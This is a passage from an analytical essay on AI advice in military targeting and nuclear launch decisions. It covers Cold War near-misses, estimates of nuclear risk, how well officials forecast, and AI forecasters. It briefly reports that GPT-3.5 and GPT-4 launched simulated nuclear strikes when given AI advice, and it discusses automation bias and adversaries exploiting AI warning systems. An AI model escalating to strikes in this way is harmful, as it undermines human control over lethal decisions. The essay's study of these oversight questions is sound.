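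AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg's sources said Maven included the school among its recommended targets and some officers trusted its recommendations too much. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the site. But EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or launched the attack itself. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment.

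Members of Congress have asked whether anyone verified the target, Military Times reported. In July they demanded the results of the military's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October. If a person did approve the strike, that approval has so far produced very little public accountability.

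Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that American commanders distinguish between AI that supports a strike and AI that controls it. At Minab, that distinction may have offered little protection. If the officer and the software both relied on the same old record, the officer was likely to miss what the software missed. The 2019 note contained the independent evidence, but it never reached the people who chose the targets.

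A slower, purely human process could have made the same mistake. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s, American target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But speed makes careful checking harder. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Spending half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or a full 24 hours for 21 teams. Planners can do some of this work in advance, although they had years to check the target at Minab and still failed to notice the school.

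### Making approval count

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into practical safeguards. One safeguard the experiment suggests is training in which officers see the AI fail. A single obvious failure brought the launch rate back almost to that of people with no AI. Such training takes little effort and is worth adopting, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it would also make officers reject good advice.

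Armed forces should also measure how well human approval works. They could include false recommendations in exercises without telling the officers, and count how many the officers approve. If officers approved nearly all of them, human control would be nominal, whatever the official policy. Analysts could use a lower rate, such as 5 percent, in estimating the risk.

Officers can catch more errors if they have information that the AI didn't use or produce. They could record their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and have someone phone the original source of an important claim. Every AI-assisted report could show which claims came from the AI and what evidence supports them. Some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. That check might have revealed the school. Palantir, the company behind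 Maven, has changed the software to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating. This may help, but a second review of an outdated database won't correct the database.

A second AI may not be an independent check either. The thesis also gave its crises to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times under each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched a strike in the fifth crisis. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched one in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may do better, but the thesis's advice to stop one AI from seeing another's conclusions still seems sensible.

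AI could also give officers reasons to doubt a warning. As Agahi explains, it might recognise that a faulty sensor had caused an alarm, or that the heat from a suspected launch didn't match that of known missiles. A country could let the AI give reasons to wait but never recommend a strike. Its mistakes would then tend to delay a response to a real attack rather than start a needless war.

Governments won't know which of these measures they need until they know where they already use AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for regular independent reviews of nuclear systems and everything connected to them. It questions what human control means when leaders rely on an AI's assessment or have to use AI to keep up. Reviews could find hidden dependencies, such as two supposedly separate warnings that come from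 one model, but they would do less about the shortage of time.

AI Frontiers proposes easing that shortage of time by limiting hypersonic weapons, which would require rival countries to agree. A country with forces and communications that could survive an attack can also gain time on its own by planning to ride one out. Its president could then wait to see whether any missiles landed instead of deciding within eight minutes whether to believe the AI.

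## How close human leaders have come to nuclear war

People have made every decision about nuclear weapons since 1945, and no country has used one in war in that time. An AI that took over these decisions would have to match that record under the parity standard, so it matters how much of the record came from good judgment and how much from luck. The most useful evidence is a few near-misses, in which someone had reason to think a nuclear war was starting.

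### Four alarms

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The American ships hunting them didn't know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface at night because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed onto the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. In a later talk, Arkhipov described planes 20 to 30 metres overhead, powerful searchlights and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon (National Security Archive, 2022, in English translation).

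Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya that Savitsky thought war had broken out, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. By Ketov's account, a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, who saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

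Ketov was on a different submarine, and the three B-59 officers who told similar stories weren't on the conning tower. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, retells one crew member's version, in which Savitsky gave the order before surfacing because he mistook practice depth charges for real ones. Arkhipov avoided both the torpedo and his own role in his talk, which is his only known public statement on the subject. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes. But Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cite later work by Savranskaya for the view that B-59 never came close to launching one.

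The popular story that Arkhipov vetoed a launch goes well beyond the evidence, but the danger was real even if he didn't. Arkhipov pointed out that a captain who had dived at once would not have considered whether the plane was firing at the submarine or past it.

In the second case, on 9 November 1979, software for testing the computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning screens. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the screens showed the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

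Officers at both places noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and detected nothing, and neither did the satellites. The officers ruled the alarm false in less than six minutes and never called the conference that would have included the president. This account comes from a memo to President Jimmy Carter by his defence secretary, Harold Brown, attached to a White House note by Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says they took eight minutes.

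Ten fighters took off anyway, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better information, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

The best-known part of the story, a 3 a.m. phone call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may belong to a different alarm. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that the call reported 250 Soviet missiles and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball places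 them in June 1980. The numbers fit June better, because a faulty chip that month made screens at Strategic Air Command show 200 missiles and then 2,020.

In the third case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 in a bunker where staff checked warnings from new satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up so that the reflected light looked like a rocket's exhaust.

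Petrov reported the alarm as false without technical proof, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He also knew the warning system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time fine-tuning the software of a system that had gone into service before it was fully ready.

It is much less clear whether Petrov prevented a war. His job was to check warnings, not to launch missiles. A warning from the bunker had to pass through at least three more command centres before a decision, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But nobody knows how his superiors would have responded to a confirmed warning in such a tense year. Russia Matters reports that Petrov said foreigners tend to exaggerate his heroism.

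The last alarm came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when a Russian warning crew detected a rocket rising from Norway with an altitude and range much like those of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each received a briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) casts doubt on this, because several sources report that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down.

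As far as anyone knows, only the 1995 alarm reached a head of state while it was still going on. Submarine officers, duty officers and a lieutenant colonel dealt with the others. These cases are therefore mostly evidence about institutions and their mid-ranking staff, and only weak evidence about how presidents decide.

### Luck or prudence

Researchers who have reviewed the whole record disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) listed 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded instead that the people in charge were prudent,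 with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios. They declined to rate how close each incident came, because experts disagree and any rating would involve a lot of guesswork.

Both verdicts give people credit for the outcome, but they differ on what would have happened with someone else on duty. If 99 out of 100 Soviet officers would have done what Petrov did, luck played little part, but if only half would have, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was about even.

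How much the outcome depended on chance probably differs from case to case. In 1979, officers in several places came to doubt the attack on their screens within about a minute, because they compared it with data from separate sensors. The system's safeguards seem to have worked, and replacing any one officer would probably have changed little. The outcome on the submarine B-59 depended much more on chance. Arkhipov could sail on only one of the four submarines, and he happened to be standing next to its captain.

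### Estimates of the yearly risk

Several researchers have tried to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war from this history. The table includes two older estimates as summarised by CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Chance that a crisis like the Cuban one occurs and leads to nuclear war | 0.02 to 0.5 percent |
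| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | Model of war between the US and Russia, using American false-alarm data from 1978 to 1983 | 0.001 to 7 percent |
| Lundgren, 2013 | Statistical model of crises, false alarms and conventional wars | 2.1 percent during the Cold War |
| Hellman, 2020 | Ruling out figures that seem too high or too low | About 1 percent (0.3 to 3) |

The top of Barrett and colleagues' range is 7,000 times the bottom, which probably accurately reflects how little we can conclude from the false-alarm data. Based on its reading of the literature, CRASSH estimates that the risk is around 0.1 percent a year and could be considerably higher.

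Hellman's newer estimate of the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, to the nearest power of ten. At 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than 1 in 500, so 10 percent is almost surely too high. At 0.1 percent, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war, which Hellman finds too optimistic. The arithmetic is enough to reject 10 percent, but rejecting 0.1 percent depends on a judgment about how dangerous the world feels. Hellman supports that judgment mainly with a study of past crises and an informal poll of about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed.

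Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, uses a more elaborate method that starts with an initial guess for each probability (a prior) and updates it based on what happened. The prior for the Cuban crisis comes from people who were there. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. (Hellman notes that another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange.) Lundgren takes a midpoint of about 21 percent as the prior, then lowers it to 7.5 percent because this crisis and others passed without war.

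False alarms contribute more to the total. Lundgren first assumes that a typical mishap has a 10 percent chance of being mistaken for an attack, and counts this guess as half a mistake in five observations. Lundgren then adds the record from the Cold War and after, which has one actual mistake in 100 units of mishap risk, with more dangerous alarms counted as more units. The updated chance is (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 100), or about 1.4 percent per unit.

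That one mistake is Petrov's case. Lundgren counts it because the Soviet system produced an alarm that its procedures treated as real, and only an unexpected report from Petrov stopped it. Without the incident, the chance per unit falls to 0.5 percent, and the chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War falls from 35 to 15 percent. More than half of this part of the risk therefore depends on whether the incident is counted.

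After adding conventional wars, Lundgren estimates a 61 percent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War. Halving all ten main assumptions lowers the estimate to 16 percent, and doubling them raises it to 95 percent. Lundgren still considers 61 percent the best estimate, but a reader who doesn't share these prior assumptions has little reason to agree.

In the model, the chance of war by mishap during the Cold War is 71 percent if leaders were under pressure throughout to launch on warning (before the enemy's missiles landed), and 18 percent without that pressure. This comparison may be more useful than the model's total, because both figures depend on mostly the same guesses. If the model is even roughly right, giving human leaders more time could reduce the risk about as much as replacing them with a decision-maker several times as reliable.

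### What 81 quiet years can show

All the central estimates above are below the limit of about 3.7 percent a year that the rule of three gives for 81 years without nuclear war. The record is only weak evidence for the lower estimates over the higher ones. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, 44 percent if it is 1 percent, and 18 percent if it is Lundgren's 2.1 percent. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 and 1 percent equally plausible should now consider 0.1 percent about twice as likely as 1 percent.

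Our survival so far may be weak evidence that the risk was low, because nobody can study a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make this point about cosmic disasters, such as a planet-destroying chain reaction, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* However common such disasters are, observers always find that their own planet has survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this bias by using the ages of planets and stars, but their reassuring result doesn't apply to nuclear war, which became possible only when people built the weapons.

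The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of low risk if such a war could have left nobody to record it. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, each with a 2 percent risk of nuclear war a year. After 81 years, about 19 have had no war. If every war leaves survivors who keep records, those 19 make up 19 percent of the planets with historians. If half the wars leave nobody, they make up about a third, and if every war leaves nobody, they make up 100 percent, whatever the risk was. Most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors, so the correction to Earth's estimated risk is likely to be modest.

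The same filter affects near-misses much more strongly. A false alarm counts as a near-miss only if someone stopped it from starting a war, so a list of near-misses includes only the cases where people succeeded.

Secrecy can hide how often people have come close to starting a nuclear war. The public didn't learn what happened on B-59 for more than 30 years. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of the false messages its own computers sent, which its staff thought happened two or three times a year. Lewis and colleagues list no incidents from China or North Korea, and they warn that this reflects how little those countries disclose.

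A year without an incident is also a poor test of anyone's judgment. If only the 13 incidents in that list were real tests, and people passed them all, the upper limit on their failure rate is about 21 percent per incident. With the 59 post-war incidents that Baum and colleagues collected, the limit is about 5 percent. The true human rate could be far lower than either limit, so an AI with a failure rate well below both could still be worse than people.

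### How often an alarm is real

An officer looking at a warning screen has a narrower problem than estimating the risk of war: the alarm has sounded, and the officer has to judge whether missiles are really coming. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the answer. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses an attack. Then

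P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 percent. In 100,000 days, which is about 274 years, the system would report one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. It is a very good system, and its alarms are still nearly always false, simply because attacks are so rare. Using the threshold from the last section, striking back on such an alarm would make sense only if a missed attack were about 100 times as bad as a needless strike.

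Real warning systems gave more false alarms than this. After the 1980 incidents, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about one every four days. Four of these led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, and none to the level that includes the president. One of the four involved real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched in a training exercise. If four serious alarms in 18 months is typical, and the daily chance of attack is still 1 in 100,000, only about 1 serious alarm in 730 would be real.

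Officers can consider evidence besides the alarm. The table starts from the 1 percent chance and uses invented figures to show the effect of one further fact at a time.

| What the officer learns | Assumption | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | | 1 percent |
| A separate sensor also shows missiles | It detects 95 percent of attacks and gives a false report 1 percent of the time | 49 percent |
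| The separate sensor shows nothing | As above | 0.05 percent |
| The alarm shows only five missiles | So do 1 percent of real attacks and 90 percent of false alarms | 0.01 percent |
| A severe crisis is under way | The daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 50 percent |

The officers in 1979 relied on separate sensors, which had detected no attack, while Petrov relied on the small number of missiles reported. His conclusion about the alarm would have held even if he had been badly wrong about American strategy. If a third of real attacks began with five missiles, perhaps to kill the leadership first, the chance that this alarm was real would still have been only about 0.4 percent.

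The same alarm is much more dangerous in a severe crisis, when it has about an even chance of leading to nuclear war. Nobody knows how well officers would handle one because, as Lundgren points out, no crisis as severe as the Cuban one happened in the later Cold War, when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning. In the model, a crisis that severe in the later period would have had a 37 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, compared with 14 percent for the actual one in 1962.

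### Whether an AI would have done better

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI in charge during three Cold War crises might have started a nuclear war in each. In 1962 almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an AI trained on the thinking of the time would probably have agreed. An AI in Petrov's place might have read the five reported missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. The third crisis was Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which aircraft carried dummy nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union responded by readying real ones. An American general, Leonard Perroots, recommended that the United States not respond in kind, but an AI that followed standard procedure would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

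Hellman describes an episode that supports this argument better than any of the three. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed to attack any Soviet missile site that shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Four days later a U-2 was shot down, and Kennedy decided not to attack. An AI that carried out the agreed policy would have bombed the site.

These examples assume, perhaps wrongly, that an AI would repeat the doctrine of its day. Brookings concedes that a very good AI might have chosen restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. Kennedy also favoured air strikes at first and changed his mind only after days of argument, so an AI given the same time and dissenting advice might have changed its mind too. People ended up choosing well in all three crises, so the examples compare people at their best with an AI that simply follows its manuals.

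Going back to the four alarms gives a more mixed picture:

- On B-59, an AI would not have panicked, but it would have been just as cut off from Moscow, and someone would have had to teach it to tell warning fire from an attack.
- In 1979, any software that compared the screens with the raw sensor data would have found the mismatch in seconds. An AI that received only NORAD's processed picture would have seen a convincing all-out attack.
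- In 1983 the machine was what failed. The satellites were new, so an AI trained on their data would have had few examples of sunlight at that angle. Petrov's argument came from outside the data, and an AI could have made it only if its designers had given it a broader view of strategy.
- In 1995 an AI with access to the foreign ministry's mail might have matched the rocket to the Norwegian notice. So might a clerk.

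In the last three cases, access to the right information mattered at least as much as who or what was judging it. This fits the account in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reads the record in almost the opposite way from the Brookings account. The paper reconstructs the alarms that the faulty chip caused and gives little credit to the people who handled them. The chip randomly put the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Officers at Strategic Air Command had a second display, with data straight from satellites and radars, that showed no attack, but on 3 June they still sent bomber crews to start their engines. By the time the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, 24 minutes after the first false reading, every command post had decided the data were wrong. The conference set off further automatic steps, and a command plane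 took off in the Pacific. Three days later the error came back while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater judged the same events far more kindly. They wrote that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false information and prevented any irreversible step. Both accounts can be right, since the officers were never close to launching anything but followed their checklists long after they had stopped believing the screens. The 2023 reconstruction includes a hypothetical in which the screen showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI instead of a few odd numbers. In that case, calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

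The repairs after June 1980 were cheap and needed no AI. NORAD began checking that outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and stopped testing its communication lines with messages formatted as attack warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before sending crews to their planes. A fair comparison would measure an AI against the human system with repairs like these, which is safer than the system that produced the alarms.

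Each of these cases tested whether people would hold back from a nuclear strike after a false alarm, and each time they did. But no nuclear-armed country has ever had to respond to a real nuclear attack, so nobody knows how often its leaders would miss one or respond too late. An AI trained on this history could easily learn to ignore every alarm, since all of them were false.

An enemy who knew that a country's AI had learned to dismiss odd-looking warnings could try to make a real attack look like a false alarm. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about people. They noticed "an air of confusion" among the command posts after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

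## How often leaders misjudge wars and forecasts

Nuclear alarms are too rare to show how well officials normally judge uncertain situations, so questions with checkable answers are a better guide. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) put such questions to 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were military officers, and the rest were civilians from places like foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. The officials, all studying at one of four military colleges, made 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023.

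### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Statements that officials thought 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

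Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a person's estimate and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one). Lower is better. Saying "90 percent" scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so someone who always says "90 percent" and is right 57 percent of the time averages 0.35. Someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent did worse than 0.25. The statements officials rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer.

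The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement put to them was true. Half of one group estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and the total was above 100 for 244 of them. Friedman thinks a similar habit may have misled American analysts in 2002, when they concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes turned out to be for ordinary rockets.

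If the same bias operates in a nuclear crisis, advisers asked "is this an attack?" would rate an attack about 10 percentage points more likely than advisers asked "is this a false alarm?" Overconfidence could do more damage. Suppose a needless strike is nine times as bad as a missed attack, so a president should strike back only if an attack is at least 90 percent likely. If advisers who say they are 90 percent sure of an attack are right only 57 percent of the time, striking has almost seven times the expected loss of waiting.

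Brief training made officials' estimates more accurate. Friedman had 689 randomly chosen officials first spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who hadn't read the explanation (lower is better). Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Any government could provide this training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who answers "50 percent" to every question, and the study didn't test how long the effect lasts.

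These were quick answers to a survey, and governments usually have more time and more people. Friedman cites research by David Mandel and Alan Barnes on 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Two smaller American studies had mixed results. So the survey is better evidence about a leader with eight minutes to decide than about a government with a month, and an AI that outperforms officials' quick judgments might not outperform the institutions they work in.

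Experts with plenty of time to think have also done badly. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and checked which came true. The experts were barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Simple rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, did better than most of them. Tetlock and colleagues later ran a project with more than 2,000 volunteers and found a small group of "superforecasters" who were consistently good. Even the ordinary volunteers were less overconfident than Friedman's officials. Events that the volunteers thought 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the officials.

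### How often states that start wars win them

Governments that start wars have become less likely to get the result they gambled on. *Is War Rational?*, by Lindley and Schildkraut, covers 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

The researchers usually counted the state that wanted to change the existing situation as the war's initiator. If both sides wanted change, they chose the one that made the first major attack. Under another common rule, the initiator is whichever state took the first military action, but that makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. The researchers averaged outcomes from two databases, in one of which wars are more readily classified as won. Initiators won 61 percent of the wars in that database and 49 percent in the other.

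| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Tie or other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73 percent | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43 percent | 37 percent | 20 percent |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33 percent | 39 percent | 28 percent |

The decline appears under every coding rule tested, although its size varies. The figure for the years after 1945 rests on only seven or eight victories, depending on the database. With so few wars, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 55 percent. The data also stop before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The trend is much weaker for the great powers. Wang and Ray's earlier study of great-power wars found that initiators won 74 percent in the nineteenth century and 67 percent in the twentieth.

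Superior strength has helped countries that start wars less than their leaders might expect. Since 1945, countries at least three times as powerful as their targets have won only 42 percent of the wars they started. Initiators won only about a fifth of the nine wars in which another country joined the defender's side. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who judges initiators by whether they got what they wanted, also finds that most have failed since 1945.

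### A lost war may not have been a bad decision

Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars to win, so a state that starts a war and loses must have miscalculated. This is a reasonable first guess, but it could be wrong in several ways.

A lost war might have been a sensible gamble. Suppose winning is worth 10 units to a country and losing costs it 3. A leader who correctly puts the chance of winning at one in three expects to gain about 1.3 units from the war, but will lose two times out of three. Real wars seldom look this attractive, since countries that started wars and lost suffered three to four times as many casualties as those that started wars and won. The calculation also leaves out the other country's dead, and would probably be negative if it included them.

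Another possibility is that fewer easy victories appear in the record because weaker states give in without fighting. Suppose that in 60 of every 100 disputes the attacker would win a war 90 percent of the time, and in the other 40 the sides are evenly matched. If every dispute leads to war, attackers win 74 percent. If the weaker side gives in without a fight in 50 of the 60 unequal disputes, attackers win only 58 percent of the remaining wars, though nobody's judgment has got worse. This may explain part of the decline. Leaving out ties, initiators since 1945 have won about 45 percent of their wars, close to what you'd expect if states mostly fight when neither side can tell who will win. Lindley and Schildkraut are right that luck can't explain the falling win rate, because there is no reason for initiators to have become unluckier, but a change in which disputes lead to war could explain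 it.

A leader may also gain from a war that the country loses. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973, and many historians think he knew he couldn't win militarily but hoped the war would force a negotiation over lost territory. Other leaders may want a war to rally voters. Lindley and Schildkraut reply, probably correctly, that a victory would usually serve these purposes better than a defeat. But where a leader does benefit from a losing war, more accurate advice won't prevent it, because the cause is the leader's goals, and an AI that shared those goals would help start the same war.

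Leaders also get the hardest problems. Suppose officials settle 95 of every 100 problems and get 2 wrong, then pass the 5 hardest to the leader, who also gets 2 wrong. The leader's error rate is 40 percent. An AI that handled all 100 and got 5 wrong would have one-eighth of the leader's error rate, but it would have made one more mistake than the officials and the leader combined.

We can't work out how often leaders misjudge wars from how often they win them. We also need to know what they expected at the time, which they rarely write down.

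### A prediction in writing

In December 1916, the First World War was deadlocked and a British blockade was causing hunger in Germany. Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the German naval staff, argued in a memorandum that submarines could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month if they attacked without warning, and that this would force Britain to ask for peace within five months. Attacking neutral ships would probably bring the United States into the war, but Holtzendorff expected it to end before American troops could affect the outcome.

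The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long resisted the plan because he feared it would bring the United States into the war. He gave way after the army's leaders backed the navy, and the Kaiser approved the plan on 9 January 1917. The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

Over the first five months the submarines sank an average of more than 600,000 tons a month, so the navy was right about the part of the forecast it could calculate. But Britain didn't ask for peace. It grew more of its own grain, controlled food supplies and gathered merchant ships into convoys, which were much harder for submarines to attack. By the summer of 1918 more than a million American soldiers were in France, and Germany accepted an armistice that November.

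This decision looks bad even without hindsight, because it depended on the British not adapting, and the chancellor had warned about the Americans. It is one of eight blunders in *Blinders, Blunders, and Wars*, a 2014 RAND study by David Gompert, Hans Binnendijk and Bonny Lin, which also covers four decisions that turned out well. They conclude that leaders who blundered relied on an oversimplified picture of the world and dismissed information that didn't fit. They chose cases already known as blunders, so their study can explain how such mistakes happen but not how common they are.

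An AI might have questioned the assumption about Britain. It might also have estimated the tonnage more precisely and made everyone more confident in the plan.

### Illness in office

Some leaders decide badly because they are ill. In a 2006 review of biographies of the 37 US presidents who served up to 1974, the psychiatrists Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz judged that 18 (49 percent) had shown signs of a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives, 10 of them while in office. Diagnosing people from biographies is unreliable, and 49 percent is close to the lifetime rate among Americans generally. Illness also doesn't always lead to bad decisions, and the presidents they judged to have had depression include Abraham Lincoln.

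Physical illness can be just as serious. Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and remained president for another 17 months, while his wife and doctor hid how ill he was.

Unlike a human leader, an AI can't have a stroke. This is an advantage, but independent medical examinations and a working procedure for replacing a president who can't do the job would remove much of this risk without AI.

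### AI against expert forecasters

Nobody has published a test in which heads of state and an AI answered the same questions. The closest comparison is with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had expected this to happen in November 2026, according to its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

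ForecastBench gives 100 points to a forecaster who is always certain and always right, and 50 to one who answers "50 percent" to everything. In October 2026 Harford reported a score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models scored a little over 61. The officials' Brier score converts to about 47 on this scale, but comparing it with these scores would be unfair because the officials answered different questions from memory, while the best AI systems look up recent news.

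The comparison with superforecasters has a similar flaw. They made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do better in teams. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients.

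AI systems may be copying some of their forecasts from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. On some questions, forecasters see the current market price, and one older model's answers followed those prices almost exactly. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the market price they saw. If AI systems match superforecasters on these questions, that may only mean that neither group adds much to the market price.

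The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. The AI team's score is zero for a tie and negative if the professionals did better. It was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions that both teams answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

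In the spring round, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins.

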